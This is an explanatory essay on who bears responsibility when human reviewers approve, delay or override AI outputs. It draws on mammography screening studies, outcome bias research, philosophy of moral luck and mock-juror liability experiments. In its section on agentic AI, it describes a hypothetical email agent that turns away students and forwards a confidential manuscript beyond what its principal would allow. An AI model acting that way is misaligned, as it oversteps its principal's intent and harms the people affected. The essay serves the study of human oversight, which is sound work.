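# Who is responsible when a human reviewer approves, delays or overrides an AI output

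## What does a reviewer of AI outputs decide, and how can it turn out?

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect. The output may be a score, a recommendation, a draft or a proposed action, and the reviewer has the power to approve, delay or reject it. Engineers and lawyers often call this a "human in the loop". It raises the question of how much responsibility for an accident or a success belongs to the reviewer, and how much to the organisation that uses the system or the company that built it.

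*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on breast-cancer screening at 12 sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's breast X-rays (mammograms). If either found something suspicious, the site held a conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists could choose to use an AI product called Vara MG, which put a "normal" tag on examinations that its model scored as clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" for examinations scored as highly suspicious. The radiologist read these first without help, and if they saw nothing suspicious, an alert appeared with the worrying region marked. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

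The radiologist is the reviewer here. The screening site is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and usually employs the reviewer. The German company Vara is the developer, the organisation that built the system, and some of its staff were among the study's authors. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The conferences recalled 541 of the women whose alerts were accepted, and 204 had cancer. Radiologists did not accept the other 1,156 alerts, and when the study came out nobody knew how many of those refusals were correct.

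The most obvious reason to have a human reviewer is to catch the AI's errors. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal. The researchers calculated that if no radiologist had looked at those examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, against 17.6% with their review, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine possible reasons why policymakers want a human in the loop, and several have little to do with accuracy. A person can explain a decision to the people it affects, treat them as more than data, and answer for the result, morally or in court. The paper includes a cynical version of that last reason, in which the human is a "liability sponge" who protects the system's creators. Some laws, including the EU's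 AI Act, now require human oversight of certain systems. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that policymakers rarely state which of these jobs they want the human to do, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the human is doing it well.

### The possible results

In any field, the reviewer can approve, delay or override an AI output. Approving means letting the output take effect, either by saying yes or by not stepping in. Delaying means holding it back to verify it, and overriding means rejecting it and doing something else. The reviewer has to choose without knowing whether the output is right or wrong.

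| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Correct approval. Things go as they should and hardly anyone notices the reviewer. | Wrong approval. The mistake takes effect with the reviewer's consent. |
| **Delay** | Needless delay. It does harm if time was short; otherwise it costs some effort and nobody notices. | Useful delay, if the check finds the mistake. If it does not, a wrong approval that also comes late. |
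| **Override** | Wrong override. A benefit goes missing, often unseen or seen only years later. | Correct override. The reviewer prevents a harm, so there is no harm for anyone to notice. |

Counting the approvals and overrides in each cell requires knowing which AI outputs were correct. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, could check this because they used old mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom were known to have had cancer (a far higher share than in real screening). Four radiologists checked first reads that came from an AI system in about half the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. In 1,760 checks, each of a single breast, they approved 1,246 correct first reads and overrode 68. They corrected 213 of the 446 mistaken first reads and approved the other 233. In 13 checks, the reviewer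 dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked.

A working clinic has no such answer key. In the German study 154,891 examinations in the AI group carried the normal tag, and about 147,000 of them went no further. If the tag was right, nothing happened that anyone would write down. The other 8,032 went to a conference anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and the 20 cancers. (Not all of these were overrides in the strict sense, since in many cases one of the two radiologists was working without the AI and never saw the tag.)

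Wrong overrides are the hardest to see. If a reviewer overrides an AI alert about a real tumour, the cancer may come to light between two rounds of screening, as an interval cancer, or at a later round. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade outlet, reported on research into such cases and raised the possibility that some AI alerts first counted as false alarms would prove right with longer follow-up. An override can therefore count as correct for years before it is found to be wrong. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) gives a reason to take the alerts seriously on average. It describes MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,915 women in which researchers noted significantly fewer interval cancers with AI support.

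Delays leave even less of a record, and neither mammography study counted them. The closest measure is reading time in the German study, where the median was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, 30 seconds for those with no confident prediction and 16 seconds for those tagged normal. Some of the extra minute for safety-net examinations presumably went to verification, but those images were also harder to read.

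Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes reviewers more likely to approve outputs, including wrong ones. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, some of which the AI had wrongly cleared. On those, radiologists working without the AI had a 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers found) than radiologists who used it. Reviewers do not always defer to AI, though. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the odds that a reviewer would overturn a mistaken first read were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. Telling reviewers who or what had made the first read also raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

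### Judging a decision by its result

Whether an output is right doesn't determine whether the outcome is good. A radiologist may rightly accept an alert for cancer, and the patient may still die of it. Another may dismiss a real tumour that never grows enough to cause harm. People who judge the reviewer afterwards usually know the outcome, and this affects how they judge the decision.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. The classic evidence comes from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which reports five experiments with students, none involving AI. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with heart trouble whose physician decided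 to do a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across all the matched pairs of cases, students' ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. In 46% of the comparisons, a student gave both versions the same rating, partly because many remembered their earlier answer. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

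Later experiments ruled out some other explanations. Students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story said, so the third experiment used gambles with known odds. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the option he rejected also affected their ratings. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have succeeded. Baron and Hershey remark that in medicine the result of the rejected option is usually unknown. Review of AI outputs is partly an exception, because software can store a rejected alert. If a tumour later appears in the marked spot, the record shows that the radiologist rejected the alert.

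In the fourth experiment, the bias extended to forecasts of the physician's future competence, even among students who thought that outcomes should not affect such forecasts. In the fifth, each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing for both of them between an ordinary deck of cards, half of it red, and a deck of unknown make-up. A red card won them $20 each. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck, then switched to the ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. But the classmate who lost had made the better decision, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay.

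The original sample of twenty students was very small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the study in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the bypass story to 692 people online, registered their hypotheses in advance, and showed each person only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death, a larger gap than in the original. Unlike in the original, most participants thought the outcome should count when judging the decision, so by their own standard the gap was not an error. Only 44 people thought it should not count, and they also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

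Neither study included people who were told no outcome, so the gap in ratings could mean that success raises the rating, that failure lowers it, or both. Each possibility implies something different about how people would credit or blame a reviewer. The mock-jury studies of radiologists who use AI do not settle this either, because they start with a patient who has been harmed.

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey grant that when a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. In their experiments, the judges had all the relevant facts, so they did not have this reason to rely on the outcome. In real disputes about a reviewer, the judge has some of the relevant facts but not all of them. For example, a log may show which alert appeared and when the radiologist dismissed it, but not what the radiologist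 saw in the image.

Hindsight bias is a separate error. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a story ended overestimate how likely that ending looked to people who did not know it. Outcome bias remains even when the probability is fixed and known to everyone, which is why Baron and Hershey stated the 8% risk outright. Suppose a radiologist dismissed an alert and the patient's cancer surfaced a year later. Someone who looks at the old mammogram and finds the tumour obvious may be showing hindsight bias. It is outcome bias if they agree that the spot looked harmless but still think worse of the radiologist because the patient fell ill. In practice, both biases can add to the blame the radiologist receives.

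### Four meanings of "responsible"

Baron and Hershey asked participants about the quality of the decision maker's thinking. They were wary of asking who was "responsible" because people may take that as a question about punishment. Aiyer and colleagues did ask about responsibility, and participants rated the decision maker as more responsible after a success (6.01 out of 7) than after a death (5.51). This result makes more sense if "responsible" means having caused the outcome than if it means being to blame.

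*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), turns the same four into plain questions. Suppose the software tags a mammogram with a visible tumour as normal, both radiologists agree, and the woman learns of her cancer a year later.

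- **Causal responsibility: what made this happen?** Porter and colleagues count someone as a cause if their conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Either radiologist could have sent the case to a conference, so each reading was a cause of the miss. The tag was a cause only if it swayed one of them.
- **Role responsibility: whose duty was it?** This covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The radiologists had to read the images with care. The site and the developer had duties of their own, such as training staff and testing the product.
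- **Moral responsibility: who is answerable?** The person must have been a cause, must have had a real choice, and must have been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame they must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. Porter and colleagues set out no matching test for deserving credit.
- **Legal liability: who must pay or face a penalty?** For negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers.

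A party can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. Both radiologists helped cause the miss, but if the tumour was too faint for a careful reader to find, neither deserves blame. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can also be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. The software can be a cause and have a task, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot be blameworthy or liable, so any blame or liability has to fall on people or organisations.

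Liability also requires actual harm. A radiologist who approves a hundred "normal" tags without looking at the scans owes no damages if all the tags happen to be correct. They have still failed in their role, because the duty to look applied before anyone knew whether the tags were right.

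## How much responsibility does a reviewer bear in principle?

The test for moral responsibility given above is whether a person had a real choice and could foresee the consequences. Philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge condition. Both come in degrees, and the same reviewer can meet them more fully on one day than on another.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses, and a pharmacist has to approve each dose before a nurse gives it. On a busy night she has ten seconds per order and sees only the drug, the dose and two buttons. In one sense she has full control, since nothing reaches the patient unless she presses "approve". But she can't see the facts that determine whether the dose is safe for this patient, such as kidney function, and she has no time to check them. She should catch a dose ten times the usual amount even in ten seconds, but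 it is hard to blame her for approving one that is wrong only for this patient.

If she instead has an hour, the patient's full records and the AI system's reasons, she has more to answer for, because she can verify the dose, ring the doctor or change the order. If she approves without opening the records, she knows as little as she did on the busy night, but her ignorance is no longer an excuse because she could easily have found out. She still isn't responsible for everything that might go wrong. If a laboratory mixed up two blood samples, checking the records would only make her more confident in the wrong dose.

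The pharmacist who had ten seconds to check each dose may still bear some responsibility for a bad approval if she accepted those conditions knowing they made checking impossible, and never reported them. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but they chose to drink. How much responsibility the pharmacist bears depends on whether she could have refused the conditions. The manager who set the ten-second limit may also be responsible, since they had more time to consider that decision than she had to consider any dose.

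### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets the two conditions. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator has control because they can learn from the manual what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this division of responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. Nobody in the building told it to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the system had changed its own settings.

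A responsibility gap can remain even when a human reviews the output. Matthias rejects human review as the "trivial solution" in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He argues that the software was meant for places without an expert, and that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That last claim turned out to be wrong. The German screening sites had two radiologists for every woman, and AI support was still associated with higher cancer detection. His other reason is more convincing. People can't supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them to follow, and the ten-second pharmacist is in that position.

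The size of the responsibility gap depends on what people must foresee to be responsible. A manufacturer who can't predict a particular error may still know roughly how often errors happen. Matthias argues that such statistics don't help assign responsibility because they can't rule out errors. But people are often to blame for taking risks without knowing how they will turn out, as when a driver runs a red light without knowing whether anyone is crossing. Similarly, a developer can be at fault for releasing a system with too high an error rate, and a deployer for giving reviewers too little time to catch the errors. That leaves a gap only where harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable care.

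Organisations often try to close the gap by assigning roles. A hospital policy might state that the pharmacist is responsible for every dose she approves. This settles whose job it is, and it may settle who has to explain or pay, but it doesn't give her more time or information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a military version of the idea, in which commanders stay in control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. They agree that such rules are necessary. However, the rules don't in themselves make commanders able to judge what they would have to judge, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, and the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software.

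In another version, the individual chooses whether to take responsibility. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether a person could do this for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it. A declaration might well create a duty to explain or compensate, but it is much less plausible that it could make someone deserve blame for an error they had no way of finding. A reviewer who is blamed anyway is in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

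In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) attribute responsibility gaps to how people think about responsibility, not to the technology. They ask which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible. If a person must already be responsible before others may hold them responsible, no policy can fill the gap. But if being responsible depends on the practice of holding one another to account, changing that practice might fill it.

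### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments called for such control without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may just press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the people and the machine together.

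Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A dosing system can fail in the same way. Suppose a drug calls for caution because weak kidneys can't clear it. If the system would recommend the same dose for a patient with failing kidneys, it isn't tracking that reason, however good its average results. The pharmacist can make up for this only if she sees the kidney tests.

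Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, so no single person understands both. The same would be true in the hospital if the developer's engineers knew that the system did badly with kidney patients, and the pharmacist knew that she would have to answer for the dose but hadn't been told about the problem.

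Tracing also gives reviewers a duty before they start work. Pilots can override the systems that steer airliners away from collisions. Van den Hoven thinks pilots should check beforehand, or have someone check for them, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and then can't avoid a crash may be responsible for it. But pilots rely on engineers and mechanics for most of what they know about the aircraft, so designers have a duty to make the check feasible. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist should ask what the dosing system is bad at before her first shift, and somebody should be able to tell her.

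Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, so two people could accept their definition of meaningful control and disagree about whether the hospital meets it. A person can also have meaningful control and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control, which is partly why the commander is culpable.

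### A measure of blame

Neither condition measures how much someone is to blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) offers a measure, building on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The basic idea is that an action is blameworthy for a bad outcome to the extent that it made the outcome more likely than what the person could have done instead.

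To work out the probabilities, Qi and colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a formal description of how some variables affect others:

$$M = (I, J, X, E, f, P)$$

- $I$ is the list of variables that the model explains, such as the recommended dose, the reviewer's decision and what happens to the patient.
- $J$ is the list of background variables that come from outside the model, such as the state of the patient's kidneys.
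- $X$ is the set of values that the explained variables can take, and $E$ is the same for the background variables.
- $f$ is the causal mechanism, a function that works out the explained variables from each other and from the background.
- $P$ gives the probabilities of the different background conditions.

All the uncertainty is in the background. Once those variables have values, $f$ determines the rest.

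Let $\phi$ (phi) stand for the bad outcome, with $\phi = 1$ if it happens and $\phi = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $a$ be the action under judgment and $a'$ an alternative. Each action changes the way the decision gets made, so each gives its own version of the model, $M^a$ and $M^{a'}$. The degree of blameworthiness, $\delta$ (delta), is:

$$\delta(a, a') = \max\{0,\ P(\phi = 1 \mid M^a) - P(\phi = 1 \mid M^{a'})\}$$

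The first probability is the chance of the bad outcome if the person does $a$, and the second is the chance if they do $a'$. The "max" makes the result zero whenever $a$ is no riskier than $a'$. Qi and colleagues apply the measure to the decision to replace human-only work with a human–AI system, but it can also apply to a single approval.

Suppose the pharmacist believes that approving the dose at once carries a 5% chance of harm, and that verifying it first would cut this to 1%. If she approves it at once, δ = 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Now suppose the AI system displays an unjustifiably high confidence score, which leads her to believe that the risks are 1% and 0.8%. Then δ = 0.01 − 0.008 = 0.002, a twentieth of the earlier value. Her action and the patient are the same in both cases, but in the second, verification seemed nearly pointless to her.

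Which figure is right depends on what the pharmacist ought to have believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug he honestly believes is harmless, but who was too lazy to read the warnings about patients with a heart condition. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities that someone who had read the warnings would have assigned. By that standard, the pharmacist's figure is 0.04 if she ignored a hospital notice that the confidence scores were unreliable, and 0.002 if she had no way of knowing.

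The developer's δ needs a separate calculation. Suppose the true risk of harm is 5% if the pharmacist doesn't verify and 1% if she does, and an accurate confidence score would have led her to verify. Then displaying the misleading score raised the risk by 4 percentage points, and the developer's δ is 0.04 if it knew or should have known about the problem. Whether the pharmacist's own δ is 0.04 or 0.002 doesn't change this, since the two figures don't have to add up to a fixed total.

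Verification also has costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply δ by (N − extra cost) / N, where the extra cost is how much higher the person's cost would have been under the alternative, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. If verification takes 30 minutes longer and N is 60, the pharmacist's 0.04 falls to 0.02. There is no correct value of N, and a larger one gives cost less weight. Qi and colleagues use a more general discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the expected costs of the two options.

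With only ten seconds, the pharmacist can't verify the dose and can only approve or reject it. If withholding the drug carried a 6% chance of the same harm, approving the dose would be safer and her δ would be zero.

The measure gives strange results when several people check the same output. Suppose a careful radiologist catches 90% of visible tumours, a careless one catches none, and the two work independently. If each expects the other to be careful, each thinks their own carelessness raises the chance of a miss from 1% to 10%, so each has a δ of 0.09. But if both are careless, they will certainly miss the tumour, whereas if both were careful, the chance of a miss would be 1%. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem among fishermen who jointly empty a fishery. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, which here would have a δ of 0.99, but leave open how to divide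 the group's blame among its members.

Qi and colleagues use a different rule for a particular error that has already happened. In the systems they consider, the AI decides when it is confident and flags the case for a human when it isn't. The human is responsible if the AI flagged the case and a human working alone would have made the same error. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for all other errors. In a test on chest X-rays, a weaker image-recognition model served as the AI and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. Under the rule, the stand-in doctor was responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. Working alone, it would also have made 83 of the others, but the AI hadn't flagged those cases. It would have avoided the remaining 73.

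No real doctor took part, so the test can't show how people behave when they review flagged cases. The rule also fits badly with the knowledge condition, because it holds the human responsible for a flagged error even if no careful doctor could have avoided it. It handles automation bias poorly too. If the AI flags a case and its suggestion then leads the doctor into a mistake they would not have made alone, all the responsibility goes to the AI and the designer of the flagging, even though the flagging worked. Porter and colleagues hold that software can't be blameworthy, so on their view the AI's share would also have to go to a person or an organisation.

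### Identical reviewers, different outcomes

The δ measure uses the probabilities from before the action, so the outcome doesn't affect it. Suppose two pharmacists, Anna and Ben, each approve a dose without opening the patient's records. The drug, the risk and the time available are the same. Anna's patient turns out to have failing kidneys and dies, while Ben's recovers. Each pharmacist has a δ of 0.04, but most people would probably blame Anna more.

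The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". In Nagel's version, people believe they should judge someone only for what that person can control, yet they constantly judge each other for results that depend partly on chance.

One response is that Anna and Ben deserve equal blame. Adam Smith defended a principle of this kind in the eighteenth century, that people with the same intentions deserve the same blame whatever follows. Anna was as careless as Ben, and she had no control over which patient she got. Defenders of this view can explain that Anna seems worse because a death draws attention to carelessness that would otherwise go unnoticed, and because outcome bias leads people to judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. But the view has the uncomfortable consequence that either Ben deserves the severe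 blame people would give Anna, or Anna deserves the mild telling-off people would give Ben.

The other response is that results matter in themselves. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, and people would think less of him if he dismissed the death as bad luck. Adams (2014) argues that someone can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault. Such responsibility normally involves some causal link between the person and the outcome, but Adams thinks the link alone isn't enough.

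Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains the lorry case using strict moral answerability. To be answerable is to owe other people an explanation of one's reasons. Kiener holds that a person is answerable if they caused a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. If they took proper care, saying so can clear them of blame, whereas proof of care makes no difference under strict liability in law. The lorry driver caused the death, and every driver has a duty to guard against accidents. He therefore owes the child's family an account of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

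Kiener argues that a duty persists when someone fails to achieve its aim. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. For the driver, the next best thing to avoiding the accident is to answer for it. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver has no decision to regret or policy to change. Kiener admits the argument isn't conclusive and presents it as the best explanation of what people expect after an accident.

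If Kiener is right, Anna and Ben can deserve equal blame even though only Anna owes a grieving family an explanation. A careful pharmacist whose patient died would owe one too, but could give a full one. The pharmacist who had only ten seconds and no records could truthfully say so, which would give the family a good reason to question her employer. This won't satisfy someone who thinks Anna deserves more blame than Ben, but they have to explain why she does when the only difference between the two cases is the patients' kidneys.

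### When the AI takes many small steps

All these reviewers judge one output at a time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that this isn't enough for AI agents, which plan and carry out long, multi-step tasks. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every action would use up the time the agent was supposed to save, but if she only reviews the overall pattern now and then, the harm may be done before she notices it.

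Reviewing each action more closely wouldn't solve this, because each may be reasonable on its own and give the reviewer nothing to override. The agent might decline one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is minor. By the end of the week, it has turned away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice, although the leader cares a great deal about supervising them. Or it might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with some reason to see it, and confidential work then circulates far more widely than she would have allowed.

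Baum and colleagues conclude that oversight has to start before the agent acts. The person in charge, or "principal", writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she checks the agent's record against these terms and revises them. If harm occurs, the main question is whether her terms and inspections were good enough for someone in her role. She doesn't need to have foreseen the particular action that caused it. If she was careless in writing the terms or checking the record, she may deserve blame. If her terms were sound but the software failed to follow them, the provider is answerable. If she took reasonable care and harm came anyway, she is strictly answerable but not to blame. More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm.

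This argument is strong against approving every step but weaker against reviewing some of them. Under the principal's own terms, the agent will refer certain risky or unfamiliar actions to a human, and Baum and colleagues say that the two kinds of oversight complement each other. Someone will therefore still review single outputs, though the cases will be fewer and probably harder. The account also covers only a single human principal. It leaves out institutions acting as principals and oversight shared by several people, as it would be in most hospitals and banks. If one team writes the terms and another handles the cases the agent refers, the second team can hardly be answerable for actions that the terms never required the agent to refer.

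Moral luck is a problem here too. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach shifts luck without removing it. It is now partly luck whether the principal's terms cover the situations that come up, and people might mistake an unlucky omission for a careless one. They reply that she is answerable whether or not things go well, and that she has an excuse if she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. But in practice luck still decides who has to answer, because a principal with identical terms and no accident has no injured party demanding an explanation. When there is an accident, the people judging the principal's excuse will also know which situation she missed, and hindsight bias will make it look easier to anticipate than it was.

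Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that their requirements create only an illusion of control. A principal could keep detailed terms, logs and records of revisions without changing anything the agent does. They reply that the requirements make this easier to spot, because the terms must give reasons as well as rules and the inspections must cover whole sequences of actions. They concede that the requirements don't prevent it. Strict answerability doesn't prevent it either, since the principal may be working under an employer's or funder's rules that she can't change, and would then have to answer for terms that are partly someone else's. Baum and colleagues think genuine oversight of high-risk agents may need capabilities that current systems lack, in which case organisations should hold off deploying those agents.

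## Is a reviewer judged more harshly for following the AI or for rejecting it?

People may criticize a pharmacist for trusting an AI system too much if she approves a harmful dose it recommended. They may also criticize her for rejecting a safe dose it recommended if the one she picks instead harms the patient. On the philosophical accounts, the blame she deserves depends on what she knew and what she could have checked. Jurors and others who would judge her in practice may care about other things, and several groups of researchers have tested which of the two mistakes they judge more harshly.

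Legal scholars had predicted both outcomes. In 2019 Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that US malpractice law could punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI system, because the law favours standard care. Surden, writing about criminal courts in 2021, expected the opposite pressure. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score, so it is safer for the judge to follow the software's recommendation.

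### Vignette experiments

The researchers mostly used vignette experiments, in which people read a short story and judge someone in it. The researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether a doctor accepted the AI's advice, and each participant reads one version chosen at random. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including age and opinion of AI, so if one group judges the doctor more harshly, the changed detail is the likely reason.

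Real court cases can't offer such a clean comparison, because no two differ only in what the AI recommended. Most malpractice cases also settle out of public view, and those that go to court can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors' opinions still matter for the cases that settle, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

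The method leaves out much of what happens at a trial. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, point out that participants get fewer details than real jurors would. They usually hear no experts arguing for each side, and they decide alone. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors judged scientific testimony better when cross-examination exposed the flaws in a weak expert's evidence, partly because it made their discussions more productive. Some earlier experiments without discussion found no such benefit. Participants who read alone about a doctor rejecting correct AI advice have nobody to remind them that AI systems also make mistakes.

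Researchers also ask different questions, such as whether the conduct was reasonable, whether the person met a legal duty, or how much blame they deserve, and the answers may differ. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and generative AI, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. A juror might well think a doctor did nothing shameful but should still pay. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants saw a decision maker as slightly less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, but they didn't punish the decision maker any less.

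### A standard dose and an unusual one

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the warning about unusual advice on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. In their scenario, taken from Price, Gerke and Cohen, a physician is treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses a system, Oncology-AI, to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose.

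In all four versions, the treatment harms the patient, so a physician who accepts the AI's advice has made a wrong approval. Tobia and colleagues treat the rejected advice as correct, so rejecting it counts as a wrong override. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. This question mirrors the legal standard of care, so a lower rating means a higher risk of liability.

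They compared four models of how people might judge the physician:

- Follow the AI: people are harsher on a physician who rejects the advice, whichever dose it recommends.
- Follow standard care: people are harsher on a physician who gives the nonstandard dose, whatever the AI recommended. Price, Gerke and Cohen described current law in roughly this way.
- Follow both: the AI's backing and the standard dose each count in the physician's favour, so a physician who accepts standard advice does best.
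- Discretion: neither makes much difference, because people leave the choice to the physician.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that people would follow both, and the ratings fitted that model best. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, then repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. The average ratings were:

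| AI's advice | Physician's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Reject | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard | Accept | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Reject | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

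(Tacconelli and colleagues' article prints the 6.07 as "60.07", which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The differences it reports between the groups fit 6.07.)

Rejecting standard advice got the lowest rating in every sample. A physician who does that goes against both the AI and normal practice, so can't cite either as a justification if the patient is harmed.

In 2020, participants rated a physician's decision to give the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't. They rated the decision to give the nonstandard dose 5.09 with the AI's backing and 3.87 without it. The AI's backing therefore raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose. Choosing the standard dose over the nonstandard one raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended the dose given.

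A physician who receives nonstandard advice from an AI can follow the AI or provide standard care, but not both. Having the AI's backing helped the physician more than providing standard care did, so accepting the advice was judged 0.54 points more favorably than rejecting it. Price, Gerke and Cohen's warning implied the opposite.

Most participants seem to have considered both the AI and standard care, since 77% rated the importance of both at or above the midpoint of the scale. The ratings behind the average also formed a single cluster whenever the AI and standard care conflicted. If the average had combined one group that looked only at the AI with another that looked only at standard care, there should have been two clusters.

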